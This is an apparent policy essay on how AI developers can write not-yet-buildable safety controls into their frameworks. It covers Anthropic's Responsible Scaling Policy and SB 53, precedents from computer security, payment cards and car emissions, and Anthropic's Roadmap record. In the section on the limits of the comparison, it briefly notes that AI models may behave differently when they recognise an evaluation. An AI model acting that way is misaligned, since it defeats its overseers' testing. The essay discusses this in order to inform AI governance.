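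Anthropic's compliance framework, the legal document, covers more kinds of danger than its Responsible Scaling Policy. In its announcement, Anthropic lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. Williams and Freund point out that since February 2026 the Responsible Scaling Policy has left out nuclear and radiological weapons and no longer mentions cyber operations. The compliance framework also has tiers for assessing models and sections on mitigations, weight security and incident handling.

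Anthropic presents its compliance framework as a description of how it assesses and reduces risks, much of it drawn from practices it has followed for years. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which SB 53 is not meant to enforce, is more ambitious. The policy includes recommendations to the industry, such as security at about SL4, but these do not bind Anthropic.

Anthropic explains that the compliance framework is for complying with SB 53 and other regulations, while the policy records what Anthropic believes best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic adds that it wants to keep the text focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important rather than expand it to cover every obligation. In a footnote, it says that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with examples such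 as threats to human existence, rather than as any statute defines it.

This explanation is credible but may be incomplete. California's threshold of 50 casualties covers many events that the policy was not meant to address, and documents written for regulators tend to fill up with matters such as reporting deadlines. But the arrangement also lets Anthropic change its highest goals without legal exposure, and a company worried about liability would have chosen the same arrangement. Nothing Anthropic has published shows how much liability influenced its decision.

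The separation may not hold. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which is a fair description of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The law has no rule for deciding which document counts when a company has two that fit. Anthropic could use its footnote on definitions to argue that the policy is not covered, but an attorney general could argue that a company may not choose which of its safety promises are enforceable by giving one a different title.

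Moving a sentence to the voluntary document also gives limited legal protection, because California's ban on misleading statements covers anything a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk, wherever the statement appears. Anthropic could miss a recommendation in the Responsible Scaling Policy without penalty, but it could not legally make a false claim to have met it. In its February announcement, Anthropic promised that its Risk Reports would address gaps between its current safeguards and its recommendations to the industry. That promise is voluntary, but deliberately understating a gap in a report could be illegal.

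Two documents are probably better for readers than one cautious document, because Anthropic would most likely have recommended less if it had to put all its recommendations into an enforceable text. But someone who reads about SL4 in the policy and hears that California makes companies follow their frameworks could easily and mistakenly conclude that California requires Anthropic to reach SL4.

SB 53 makes it harder for a company to drop a commitment in secret but still allows it to do so publicly. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it praised the law for ensuring that companies could not "quietly" abandon their transparency practices as competition intensified. Two months later, it gave up its promise to pause and published a long explanation. If the old policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, the law would have required it to publish the new text and a justification,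 and it did both anyway.

### Putting the requirement in the law

A legislature can weaken a company's incentive to delete wording from its framework by putting some requirements in a statute, which the company cannot edit. On 21 August 2026, two weeks after pausing part of its work on Astra, OpenAI asked California to do this. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier.

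Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to afford the staff and technology. He thought the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI says its new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it has an interest in making its rivals pay for similar ones.

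OpenAI was asking the state to require things OpenAI had just built. That fits Karnofsky's observation that officials find it much easier to require what developers already do. A statute written this way would stop companies from removing controls that work today. It would do little for controls that nobody can yet build, because a legislature that required one would, like a developer, have to either enforce the impossible or word the duty so loosely that everyone complies.

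Anthropic's proposal for a federal law suggests another way to reduce the pressure. Its summary calls for developers to publish a framework and for the law to forbid them from lying about their compliance, but it does not mention a penalty for failing to comply. If Congress punished only lying, a developer could list a control it did not know how to build and report every year that the control was still missing, without breaking the law. But it could do the same with a control it could easily have implemented.

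## Standards in other fields that ran ahead of practice

Standard-setters in other fields have also written requirements that few or none could meet. The US Defense Department described computers more secure than anyone could build. A group of software engineers put an ambitious top level in its standard and later removed it. The payment-card industry gave businesses three years' notice of requirements that were difficult but possible. Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions by 90 percent when no production car came close to meeting that target. These requirements ranged from advice to law, so they help show how binding an ambitious requirement needs to be.

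### The class beyond A1

The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), often called the Orange Book, set out how far the government could trust a computer with classified information. A government centre rated commercial products from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. The department also wanted manufacturers to use the classes as a guide to what to build, and buyers to write them into contracts.

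To earn an A1 rating, a manufacturer had to write a mathematical model of its security rules and prove it consistent. It also had to write a formal specification of the trusted computing base, the parts of the system that enforce those rules, and show that the specification fitted the model. It then had to show, though only informally, that the code matched the specification. The department required the evidence to be consistent with the state of the art in the approved verification tools, so the standard could rise as the tools improved. Only a handful of products ever earned the rating.

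After A1 came a short section headed "Beyond Class (A1)". The department wrote that most of the improvements it had in mind were "beyond current technology" and that the discussion was "intended to guide future work". It listed four areas:

- **Architecture:** a demonstration that the trusted computing base really does protect itself and check every attempt to reach data.
- **Testing:** software that generates some of the test cases automatically from the formal specification.
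- **Verification:** proof that the source code itself is correct, using formal methods where feasible.
- **Design environment:** a trusted facility where only cleared staff work on the system.

The department also expected future evaluators to consider the hardware, the compilers that turn source code into executable programs, and covert timing channels, through which one program leaks secrets to another by varying how long its operations take.

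As with SL5, some of this could be done immediately. A defence contractor could have put cleared staff in a secure building in 1985. But the department did not turn the list into a class that products could be awarded. Although several of the items contain the word "must", there was no rating for manufacturers to claim or evaluators to certify.

Researchers reached the hardest item 24 years later. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), by Gerwin Klein and colleagues, presented a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of C code, the core of a small operating system, matched their specification. The proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly, though the department had wanted those checked too. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors but did not cover timing channels. The department had cancelled the Orange Book in 2002,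 so seL4 could not have earned a rating under it.

The section was a good forecast, but it is weak evidence that describing a control before it can be built speeds its development. The Department of Defense took its list from research already under way, which might have continued without the list. The department also recognised that manufacturers needed customers. It warned that companies would not be motivated to build trusted systems until enough people agreed they were needed, which would not happen while people thought the systems served only national security.

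The section at least did no harm. Readers learned that A1 was not perfect security, and nobody could advertise a product as exceeding A1.

### Level 4 of SLSA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary standard for preventing tampering with software after it is written and before it is delivered. In the SolarWinds attack, for example, intruders took over the system that assembled the company's software and inserted malicious code each time the system ran. The first version of SLSA, from 2021, had four levels. Its maintainers called Level 4 "the ideal end state" and warned that it could take years to achieve.

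Level 4 required two trusted people to approve every change to the source code. The build, the process that turns source code into a finished program, had to be hermetic, meaning that the team declared every input in advance and the build ran without network access. It also had to be reproducible, meaning that anyone who repeated it with the same inputs would get a bit-for-bit identical file. A team that could not make its build reproducible had to explain why.

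The maintainers had already softened some of these rules. They described the ban on network access as "best effort", strong enough to deter a reasonable team from cutting corners but not to stop a determined attacker. They marked the exception for projects whose history began before the rules as "TBD". They also warned that the definitions might change, especially at Levels 3 and 4.

Some organisations thought Level 4 was within reach. SUSE, a Linux company, published a comparison of its own build service with the requirements. This was a self-assessment, but it suggests that Level 4 was closer to being achievable than a device that never releases a model's weights.

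SLSA's maintainers left Level 4 out of version 1.0, released in 2023, which they described as "more stable and better defined than v0.1, but less ambitious". They said that hermetic builds and several other requirements would probably need changes that broke compatibility with earlier versions. They preferred to publish a small, stable base that organisations could adopt without redoing the work later. They also divided the standard into separate tracks. Under the old scheme, a team that greatly improved its build system got no credit until it also met the source code and other requirements at the same level.

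*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a report on a meeting of software supply chain practitioners, attributes the removal of hermetic and reproducible builds more simply to how hard they are in practice. This is compatible with the explanation that the definition was unfinished, since a requirement that many teams cannot meet will attract requests to change it. But Level 4 should return once someone finishes the definition if that was the only problem, and it may never return if the requirements were too hard.

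So far it has not. In 2023 the maintainers had plans for a new Build Level 4. By version 1.2, SLSA's *Future directions* described it only as something the standard could include, and said the old requirements "may or may not" be part of it. Of two working drafts for a later version, one keeps that passage and the other leaves out any mention of Build Level 4 without explanation. The maintainers may still change either draft.

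Other parts of the original plan have returned in smaller pieces. SLSA version 1.2 added a track for source code, and a working draft contains another for the outside components a program uses. The maintainers have also proposed crediting software for two-person review even where it does not meet a level's other requirements. Hermetic and reproducible builds have no level of their own.

People still wanted them after they were removed from the standard. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) records that reproducible builds have "resurfaced as a goal", although few teams can use them consistently. Nobody knows whether more teams would be using them if Level 4 had stayed. The lower levels gained the stability that the maintainers wanted, but participants at the same meeting were still unsure how to interpret them. The lower levels were also still hard to verify. At the earlier meeting, participants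 complained that software producers usually vouch for their own levels, and that such statements can be misleading or fabricated.

### Future-dated requirements in PCI DSS

Businesses that handle payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. The PCI Security Standards Council writes it, and card companies and banks enforce it. Version 4.0 came out in March 2022. *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3* (Sutcliffe, 2023) lists 53 new requirements for everyone and 11 more for service providers. Of these 64, 13 applied as soon as a business was assessed under the new version. The other 51 were best practice until they became mandatory on 31 March 2025.

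The Council expected businesses to be able to meet all of these requirements, so none was a research-stage control, but the case does show how well a fixed date prepares people for difficult work. Sutcliffe, a senior official at the Council, asked on a slide whether the dates would change and answered "NO".

In a survey reported by Corporate Compliance Insights (2023), 90 percent of the 250 people responsible for PCI DSS decisions in North America worried that their organisations would miss the deadline, and 64 percent thought they would probably need an extension. Two weeks before the date, Protegrity's *PCI Readiness Survey* (2025) found that only 32 percent of organisations felt fully prepared. Protegrity sells data-protection products, so it benefits if businesses feel unprepared. Neither survey measured how many businesses complied on the day, but together they suggest that a lot of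 work remained unfinished after three years' notice.

The Council kept its date but reduced what some merchants had to report. Small online shops that leave all card handling to approved outside companies can assess themselves with a short questionnaire called SAQ A. Two of the new requirements were to control which scripts, or small programs, ran on payment pages and to detect tampering with those pages. On 30 January 2025, two months before the deadline, *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A* (Malone, 2025) announced that the Council had removed both requirements from the questionnaire after complaints about their complexity, along with a related risk analysis.

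In their place, merchants had to confirm that their site was "not susceptible to attacks from scripts". The Council had replaced two specific tasks with an outcome that no merchant can guarantee. It later explained that merchants could rely on the dropped techniques or on confirmation from their payment provider, which made the statement easier to check. Malone stressed that the requirements remained in PCI DSS, but the change made a large practical difference to merchants that only had to complete the questionnaire.

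The exemption may also have spread to merchants undergoing full assessments. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Update to FAQ 1331* (May 2025) clarified that such a merchant could use a questionnaire's shorter list of requirements as a guide to which ones applied, if its assessor agreed that this was an acceptable way to secure the merchant's systems.

An assessor writing in TrustedSec's *Playing Games with PCI Compliance Deadlines* had heard of other organisations that planned to gain time by holding their annual assessment just before the new requirements took effect. Some seemed to believe this gave them until the next assessment, nearly a year later, to comply. The assessor considered this deliberate non-compliance but admitted that it could be difficult to detect.

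How hard it is to check when a business started complying depends on what evidence the requirement leaves. One of the new rules requires businesses to encrypt security codes and similar data if they store them before a payment is authorised. They must delete the data afterwards, so an assessor who finds the encryption working in March cannot tell whether it was working the previous April. Quarterly scans by an outside company are much easier to check, because a missing report shows that the business started late. A compliance date is therefore most useful when the control produces dated records.

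### The 1970 Clean Air Act

In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, Congress set emission standards for cars that manufacturers had no production technology to meet. From the 1975 model year, emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons had to be at least 90 percent lower than in 1970 cars. From the 1976 model year, nitrogen oxides had to be at least 90 percent lower than in 1971 cars. Legal scholars call such a rule "technology-forcing" because the legislature bases the standard on the result it wants and leaves industry to work out how to meet it.

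Carmakers had shown little urgency before. In 1969 the Justice Department had accused them of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting wrongdoing.

The Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone each deadline by a year, but a manufacturer could not get the delay just by saying the target was infeasible. It had to show that it had made every good-faith effort to meet the target and that the technology was not available. The agency also had to consider the public interest and the findings of the National Academy of Sciences.

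In 1972 the EPA refused the first requests for a delay. A federal appeals court sent the decision back in February 1973, in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, because it doubted the agency's prediction that the technology would be ready. The court also reasoned that an unnecessary delay would mean somewhat dirtier air for a year, while a mistaken refusal could, in theory, close down the American car industry, on which about one job in seven depended. The judges did not believe that the government would ever let that happen. Critics had a similar doubt about Anthropic's promise to pause, since people may not believe a threat if carrying it out would be ruinous.

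Two months later the EPA granted the delay but set interim limits, with stricter ones in California. Manufacturers responded by fitting catalytic converters to most new American cars in the 1975 model year. These devices pass the exhaust over precious metals, which help turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the converters, so the EPA also required many filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. From 1981, "three-way" converters that also break down nitrogen oxides became common.

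Honda had built an engine that met the original 1975 limits in tests without a catalyst. The largest American companies were still arguing that nobody could meet the limits on time across a full range of cars. They may have been right about their own cars, but Honda's success made it harder to argue that the goal was impossible.

The full standards still arrived late. Between 1973 and 1977 the EPA postponed limits three times and Congress did so twice.

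| Pollutant | Limit (grams per mile) | First model year under the original timetable | Model year in which the limit took effect nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some cars |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, when a gradual introduction began |

Congress was unusually candid when it found that carmakers could not meet its limit on nitrogen oxides. In 1977 it set a weaker limit of 1 gram per mile for 1981 and kept the original 90 percent cut as a "research objective". In 1990 it made 0.4 grams per mile mandatory again.

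Scholars generally count the Act as a success for technology-forcing, despite the delays. In *Implementing Technology-Forcing Policies* (2005), David Gerard and Lester Lave examine its first decade and emphasise that such a rule's success depends on whether companies believe the regulator will enforce it, because otherwise they have little reason to spend heavily on research. The Act's history fits this view. The 1975 deadline was too early for the full standard, but the EPA set interim limits when it delayed the standard, so manufacturers that had prepared still had to use what they had built.

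The 1970 car emissions target also complicates the view that a forcing function should be achievable. Car companies would have said at the time that they could not meet it, and they were mostly right about the original timetable. Yet a weaker target chosen to suit them would probably have delayed the catalytic converter.

### Limits of the comparison

The car rules worked under conditions that AI frameworks mostly lack. One was that regulators could measure the result. An inspector could put a car through a standard driving test, collect the exhaust and weigh the pollutants, so Congress could require a 90 percent cut without knowing how a catalyst would work. A cap on outgoing data can be checked in a similar way, but most of the hardest AI controls cannot. A detector of attacks on an AI model also has to work against people who study it and adapt, whereas exhaust gas does not adapt to a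 catalytic converter.

Even good measurements can mislead if the system being tested can detect the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Similarly, AI models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation.

Carmakers also faced much heavier penalties than AI developers do under California law. They could not legally sell a model without a certificate from the EPA, and the fine for each car that broke the rules was up to $10,000, more than most new cars cost at the time. For 100,000 cars, that comes to $1 billion. California can fine an AI developer up to $1 million for a violation of the developer's own framework. The car rules also applied to every company that sold in the United States, so a manufacturer that spent money on catalysts did not lose ground to rivals that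 avoided the expense. An AI developer that stops alone could fall behind rivals that continue.

The biggest difference is who could change the text. Carmakers repeatedly got their deadlines moved, but each time they had to persuade an agency or Congress with evidence that opponents could challenge. Payment-card businesses had a weaker version of this constraint, since they could complain to the Council but not edit its standard. SLSA is the closest match to an AI framework, because the industry maintains it by consensus and could remove its top level without anyone else's permission. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to drop its promise to pause, and OpenAI can decide for itself what a Critical standard requires.

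## Ways to write a research-stage control into a framework

A developer can write a research-stage control into its framework in at least seven ways. It can require the control and halt until the control is in place, require it once the technology is ready, set a fixed date for it, or promise a particular research result. It can also avoid binding itself by recommending the control to the whole industry, making it a public goal, or regularly reporting that the control is missing.

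None of the seven options does everything an ideal clause would. An ideal clause would tell staff and suppliers what to work on, let an outsider show that the developer had failed, and still bind the developer when complying became expensive. It would also give the developer no reason to understate how dangerous its models are.

Confidential computing for model weights is a good example for testing these approaches because it partly exists. RAND included it in SL4 "when available". In the clauses below, "sealed hardware" means accelerators that run only audited code that can output nothing except the model's answer, and that keep the weights unreadable even to someone who controls the rest of the computer or physically tampers with it. These are roughly RAND's conditions, and commercial chips did not meet them in mid-2026. The clauses are illustrations, not quotations from any framework.

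### Clauses that bind the developer

The plain requirement with a halt might read:

> We will not train or run a model that has crossed our threshold for automating AI research unless its weights are in sealed hardware.

The developer breaches this clause if it trains or runs such a model on ordinary accelerators. Staff know exactly what they need, and an inspector can see which chips the company uses. But the clause applies only once the developer declares that a model has crossed the threshold. Nobody sells the hardware, so the developer would then have to stop indefinitely. Karnofsky felt pressure for this reason to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities. A trigger that needs no judgement, such as the amount of computing power used in training, would remove that pressure. But it would also halt large models that turned out to be harmless, and the developer would probably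 rewrite the clause sooner.

A better version of RAND's "when available" would say who decides:

> Each year we will pay an independent laboratory to test whether the leading accelerators on sale qualify as sealed hardware. Within 12 months of one qualifying with a speed loss below 20 percent, we will keep our most capable model's weights only in hardware that has passed.

The developer is in breach if it skips the annual test, or if it still keeps the weights in other hardware a year after a chip has passed. The clause never requires anything impossible, and it doesn't depend on any finding about the model, so the developer gains nothing by understating what the model can do. But it rewards waiting, because a developer that doesn't want to pay for sealed hardware is better off if no chip ever passes. Large AI companies are also among the customers whose orders influence what chip makers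 build. The developer also chooses the 20 percent limit, and could set it so low that no secure chip would ever qualify.

A fixed date deals with the waiting:

> From 1 January 2029, we will keep our most capable model's weights only in sealed hardware.

Any copy in other hardware on that day is a breach. Because of the date, chip makers can expect a customer, so of the seven, this sends suppliers the clearest signal. A date doesn't guarantee that the work gets done. Many payment-card businesses felt unprepared even after three years' notice of controls that already existed. The developer that set the date can also move it, though it could make this harder by fixing the terms of an extension in advance. For example, the terms could require an outside reviewer to find that the developer had tried in good faith and that the hardware did not exist, and require the developer to meet an interim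 standard, as American carmakers did in the 1970s.

The developer can also promise to find something out:

> By 30 June 2027, we will publish an outside laboratory's report on running our largest model on the best confidential-computing hardware on sale. The report will state how much speed was lost and describe every attack that exposed the weights.

The developer would breach the clause by publishing nothing by that date or by leaving out the attacks. A report that the hardware failed every test would satisfy it. A developer can therefore make this promise honestly without knowing whether the control is feasible, which it can't do with a promise to halt or to implement the control by a set date. The clause is also much easier to check than a general duty to invest in research because it requires a specific report, though publishing that report does not itself make the weights safer.

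Anthropic considered a similar project, an analysis of whether it could adopt confidential computing throughout the development of a model. The analysis was one of seven candidates for "moonshot" security projects in a February 2026 list, archived in Anthropic's *Previous goals*. Anthropic chose two other projects.

### Clauses that do not bind

A recommendation to the industry might read:

> Every developer with a model that could double the pace of AI progress should keep its weights in sealed hardware.

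A framework can state the control as a recommendation. A developer cannot breach a recommendation, though it could lie about following one. Anthropic describes its own recommendations as a "north star" for planning its safeguards and its work on public policy. A recommendation keeps a demanding standard in print and gives nobody a reason to slant a finding, but it doesn't give anyone at the company a task or a deadline.

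A public goal supplies both:

> We aim to run all internal research on our most capable model in sealed hardware by 1 July 2028. We will publish whether we succeeded.

Missing the goal is not a breach, but failing to report the result is.

Under gap disclosure, the developer promises only to describe what is missing:

> Every six months, we will publish what share of the accelerators holding our most capable model's weights fall short of sealed hardware, how they fall short, and what we do instead.

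The developer breaches the clause if its report omits something or gets something wrong. The clause applies from the first day, whatever the model can do. An auditor or an employee can check the figures, though other readers cannot, and California already penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Such a report might tell thieves where to look, but the developer can mostly avoid this by publishing the overall share and giving the details only to the auditor.

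Anthropic has used all three non-binding forms since February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky explains that a single list in the old policy was meant to recommend what would make AI safe worldwide, assess risk in public, and push the company to build safeguards. The new policy separates these functions, with recommendations in a table, assessments in Risk Reports, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap meant to push the company to build safeguards.

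### The record of the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic calls the Roadmap's dated goals "ambitious but achievable". While drafting them, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked who would need to be involved in each goal, whether those people thought it was doable, and in what circumstances the company might regret promising it. The public version of the Roadmap has redactions, but all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full text.

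Anthropic grades the goals itself. It keeps a dated log of changes and archives the old wording. For many goals, it stated in advance how confident it was. By 19 October 2026, the record was as follows.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Declared achieved on 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
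| Plan and prototype a highly secure research environment | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Prototype a way to trace outputs to a set of weights | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" in full |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared achieved on 8 July |
| Train and test models against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired, partly unmet |
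| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Pending |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Pending |
| Make a long list of ordinary security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Pending; extended in October |

The moonshot goal was very easy at first. Anthropic had to choose and begin one to three projects by 1 April and set further goals for them, and it was "highly confident" that it would. On 2 April it announced that it had launched the projects and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. The announcement was accurate, but choosing two projects made no model safer, and anyone who heard only that Anthropic had achieved its moonshot goal would have overestimated its progress. The new goals were harder. Anthropic had to list the components needed for the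 secure environment, make a first estimate of its costs and timelines, and build a working prototype for the tracing project. Starting with an easy goal and then tightening it seems a sensible way to approach a control that nobody knows how to build.

The October grades are fair on the whole, though a stricter marker might have lowered the one for the secure environment. Anthropic produced the list it had promised for that project, but the project description also included matching physical security, which Anthropic mostly left aside. The tracing prototype runs on live outputs. While building it, Anthropic began to digitally sign all model output moving through its internal systems, which has already caught one harmless fault.

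Anthropic then removed the moonshot goal from the Roadmap and did not set a new one. It plans to run some models in isolation but gives no date beyond "the near future", and it now lists the physical security of data centres among its ordinary improvements. The part of the Roadmap closest to research-stage controls therefore no longer has its own deadline.

The alignment goal went worse. It concerned Claude's constitution, the document describing how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic promised to keep the public version current, check a sample of its training data against it, and thoroughly test its arguments that the models are aligned. In July it changed the deadline for publishing revisions from 90 days after an internal update to 90 days after it deploys a model trained on the update, and called this a clarification. If Anthropic revised the constitution in January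 and first deployed such a model in June, the deadline would move from April to September. The new rule is looser, although there is some sense in publishing the text that a deployed model was trained on.

Anthropic retired the goal in October, 18 days after the target date. It had stopped the routine check of training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It had also tested its alignment arguments less than it intended. Anthropic's stated confidence was a poor predictor of which parts of its alignment assessments would go well. The parts that relied on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, went well even though Anthropic had been only moderately confident about them. It had been highly confident about the rest, which included the testing that fell short, but had warned that it would need to do more of that testing.

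In the Roadmap, Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious merely because it cannot achieve them. It said it was retiring the alignment goal to think about which goals work best. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision was due to that rethinking and how much to failure to meet the goal, and the archive describes goals as completed, fulfilled or retired but never as missed.

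Anthropic read its policy goal more generously. It had promised proposals for managing AI risks "globally", and it counted its Advanced AI Framework as meeting the goal, although Anthropic (2026) wrote that document primarily for the US federal government and left other governments to adapt it. Two policy goals replaced this one. The one on slowing the pace of AI development is hard to fail, because Anthropic can meet it by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one by 15 January 2027.

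Readers can make all these criticisms because Anthropic kept the old wording and dated its changes, including a correction to a mistyped deadline. This record makes the Roadmap much easier to check than the unwritten ASL-4.

However, it binds the company only weakly. Because the company can reschedule the goal by itself, delays like the decision in May to postpone the secure environment are to be expected, though that decision may well have been right. Karnofsky reports that people at Anthropic debated whether the Roadmap could be as powerful as the old policy without the threat of a delay. He was fairly optimistic, because he thought embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews would still give people a strong reason to deliver.

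### Whether the Risk Reports disclose the gaps

When Anthropic announced the new policy, it promised that its Risk Reports would address "any gaps" between its safeguards and its recommendations to the industry. The policy itself contains a narrower commitment to discuss whether Anthropic's models have crossed the thresholds and, "as relevant", whether the company meets the corresponding standards.

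The difference mattered in the first report, from February 2026. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic thought its more closely guarded models might have crossed the threshold, and concluded that it met the recommended standard. For new weapons, where it recommends security at roughly SL4, it concluded that its models were below the threshold and did not compare its security with SL4.

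Anthropic gave much of the missing information in an appendix. It wrote that its ASL-3 protections do not cover insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights, state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten other groups with state-level resources. Defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". This admission is candid, but it describes attackers rather than controls. Anthropic listed ten notable controls that it has, but did not list any that it lacks. Confidential computing is not among the ten, so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic uses it or how much of SL4 is missing.

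So the February report only partly fulfilled the promise. The condition "as relevant" also reintroduces a milder form of the problem with halts. If a developer has to list its gaps only after a model crosses a threshold, it has one more reason to conclude that no model has crossed it.

Anthropic was more forthcoming about weaknesses in the safeguards it already had. It disclosed that it had cut back a form of monitoring described in its 2025 safeguards report, and that it was fixing privately discovered jailbreaks more slowly than it had hoped. It had not extended its filters to all requests that might help an expert team design a new weapon, and it was unsure whether it could make that risk very low without hindering legitimate biology too much. Under the policy, once a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic has to keep its practice in line with the description or report noteworthy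 changes.

A developer cannot disclose a gap it has not noticed. The February report came out during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters on the platforms where contractors chat with its models to give feedback. In August Anthropic wrote that it had not considered those platforms as a source of risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". It thought the gap was very unlikely to have caused real harm, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it concluded that other problems of the same kind were now more likely.

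Outside reviewers can find some of what a developer misses. After METR reviewed one section of the February report, Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated those changes. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when the report appeared.

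### The case against goals and reports

Mowshowitz objects that "public goals" are not commitments, and that a company that promises to make a good argument also decides what counts as one. Karnofsky accepts much of this. He writes that the policy requires Anthropic to publish Roadmaps and Risk Reports but not to make them good, and that the flexibility to do the right thing also allows a company to do nothing. But he argues that outsiders can compare different companies' documents, so good ones will put pressure on other companies.

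In March 2026, Williams and Freund knew of no other leading developer that explained its decisions to proceed in as structured a way as Anthropic. Until others do, readers can compare Anthropic only with its own past. Williams and Freund still valued the Roadmap because its near-term goals make it easier than the undefined ASL-4 did to judge whether the company is moving towards its recommendations.

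The reports have so far been better than the text requires. Mowshowitz was sceptical of them at first but wrote in August that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed a lot of information it did not have to, some of it alarming. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is weaker evidence about reporting commitments in general, since the same wording would permit a much thinner report from another company, or from Anthropic in a year when it had more to hide. A developer could reduce that risk by specifying the minimum contents in its framework, such as a table that gives the status of every SL4 control whether or not any model has crossed a threshold.

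### Comparison and combinations

| Device | Shows direction? | Can an outsider refute compliance? | Binds when costly? | Distorts risk assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement with a halt | Yes, if it names the control | Yes for the control, rarely for the threshold | Yes, until the developer rewrites it | Strongly |
| "When available", with a readiness test | Weakly, because it rewards waiting | Yes, if an outsider runs the test | Yes, once a product passes | Little, but puts pressure on the test |
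| Fixed date | Strongly, to suppliers as well as staff | Yes | Yes, until the developer moves the date | Little |
| Named research result | Yes, towards the next step | Yes, on whether it delivered | Partly, since the cost is limited | Little |
| Recommendation to the industry | Yes, but assigns no work | There is no compliance to refute | No | Little |
| Graded public goal | Yes, in the near term | Partly, because the developer gives the grade | No | Little, but puts pressure on the grade |
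| Gap disclosure | Yes, if it uses a fixed list | Yes, with an auditor's access | It binds the developer to report, not to repair | Little, unless a threshold triggers it |

Only a halt stops a dangerous model, but it is also the device most likely to bias the assessment of whether a model is dangerous. Halts work best with controls that developers can already build, because a developer can then declare that a model has crossed a threshold without facing a stop of unknown length. A framework could attach halts to those controls and use the other devices for research-stage controls.

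A research duty works especially well with a readiness test. The duty makes the developer find out what the technology can do, which it might otherwise prefer not to know, and the test obliges it to act if the technology is ready. A recommendation also works well with gap disclosure, because the recommendation states the full standard and the disclosure shows how far the developer is from meeting it. Anthropic already has both, and would only need to drop the words "as relevant" to connect them. Public goals mainly need to be graded by someone other than the developer. METR's staff now have much the same access as an Anthropic employee, so they could grade the Roadmap against wording that the company had fixed in advance.

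For confidential computing, a combined clause could read:

> Each year we will publish the results of an independent laboratory's test of whether the leading accelerators qualify as sealed hardware. Within 12 months of one passing, we will keep our most capable model's weights only in hardware that has passed. Until then, we will report every six months how far our hardware falls short of passing, and a second employee must approve all access to the weights. If we cannot maintain this approval rule, we will stop using the model until we can.

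The developer can provably breach this clause in four ways: by running no test, by not moving within 12 months, by filing a false report or none, or by allowing access without a second approval. Anthropic already requires a second employee's approval, so the halt depends on a step a company can take today. A fixed date for the first passing chip would add pressure on suppliers, provided the developer also fixed the terms for extending that date.

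If no chip ever passes, though, a developer could comply with the combined clause for years while running a very dangerous model on hardware that a foreign intelligence service could break into. To prevent that, the framework would have to require a halt until a chip passes, and someone other than the developer would have to decide when a model has crossed the threshold and whether the text may change.
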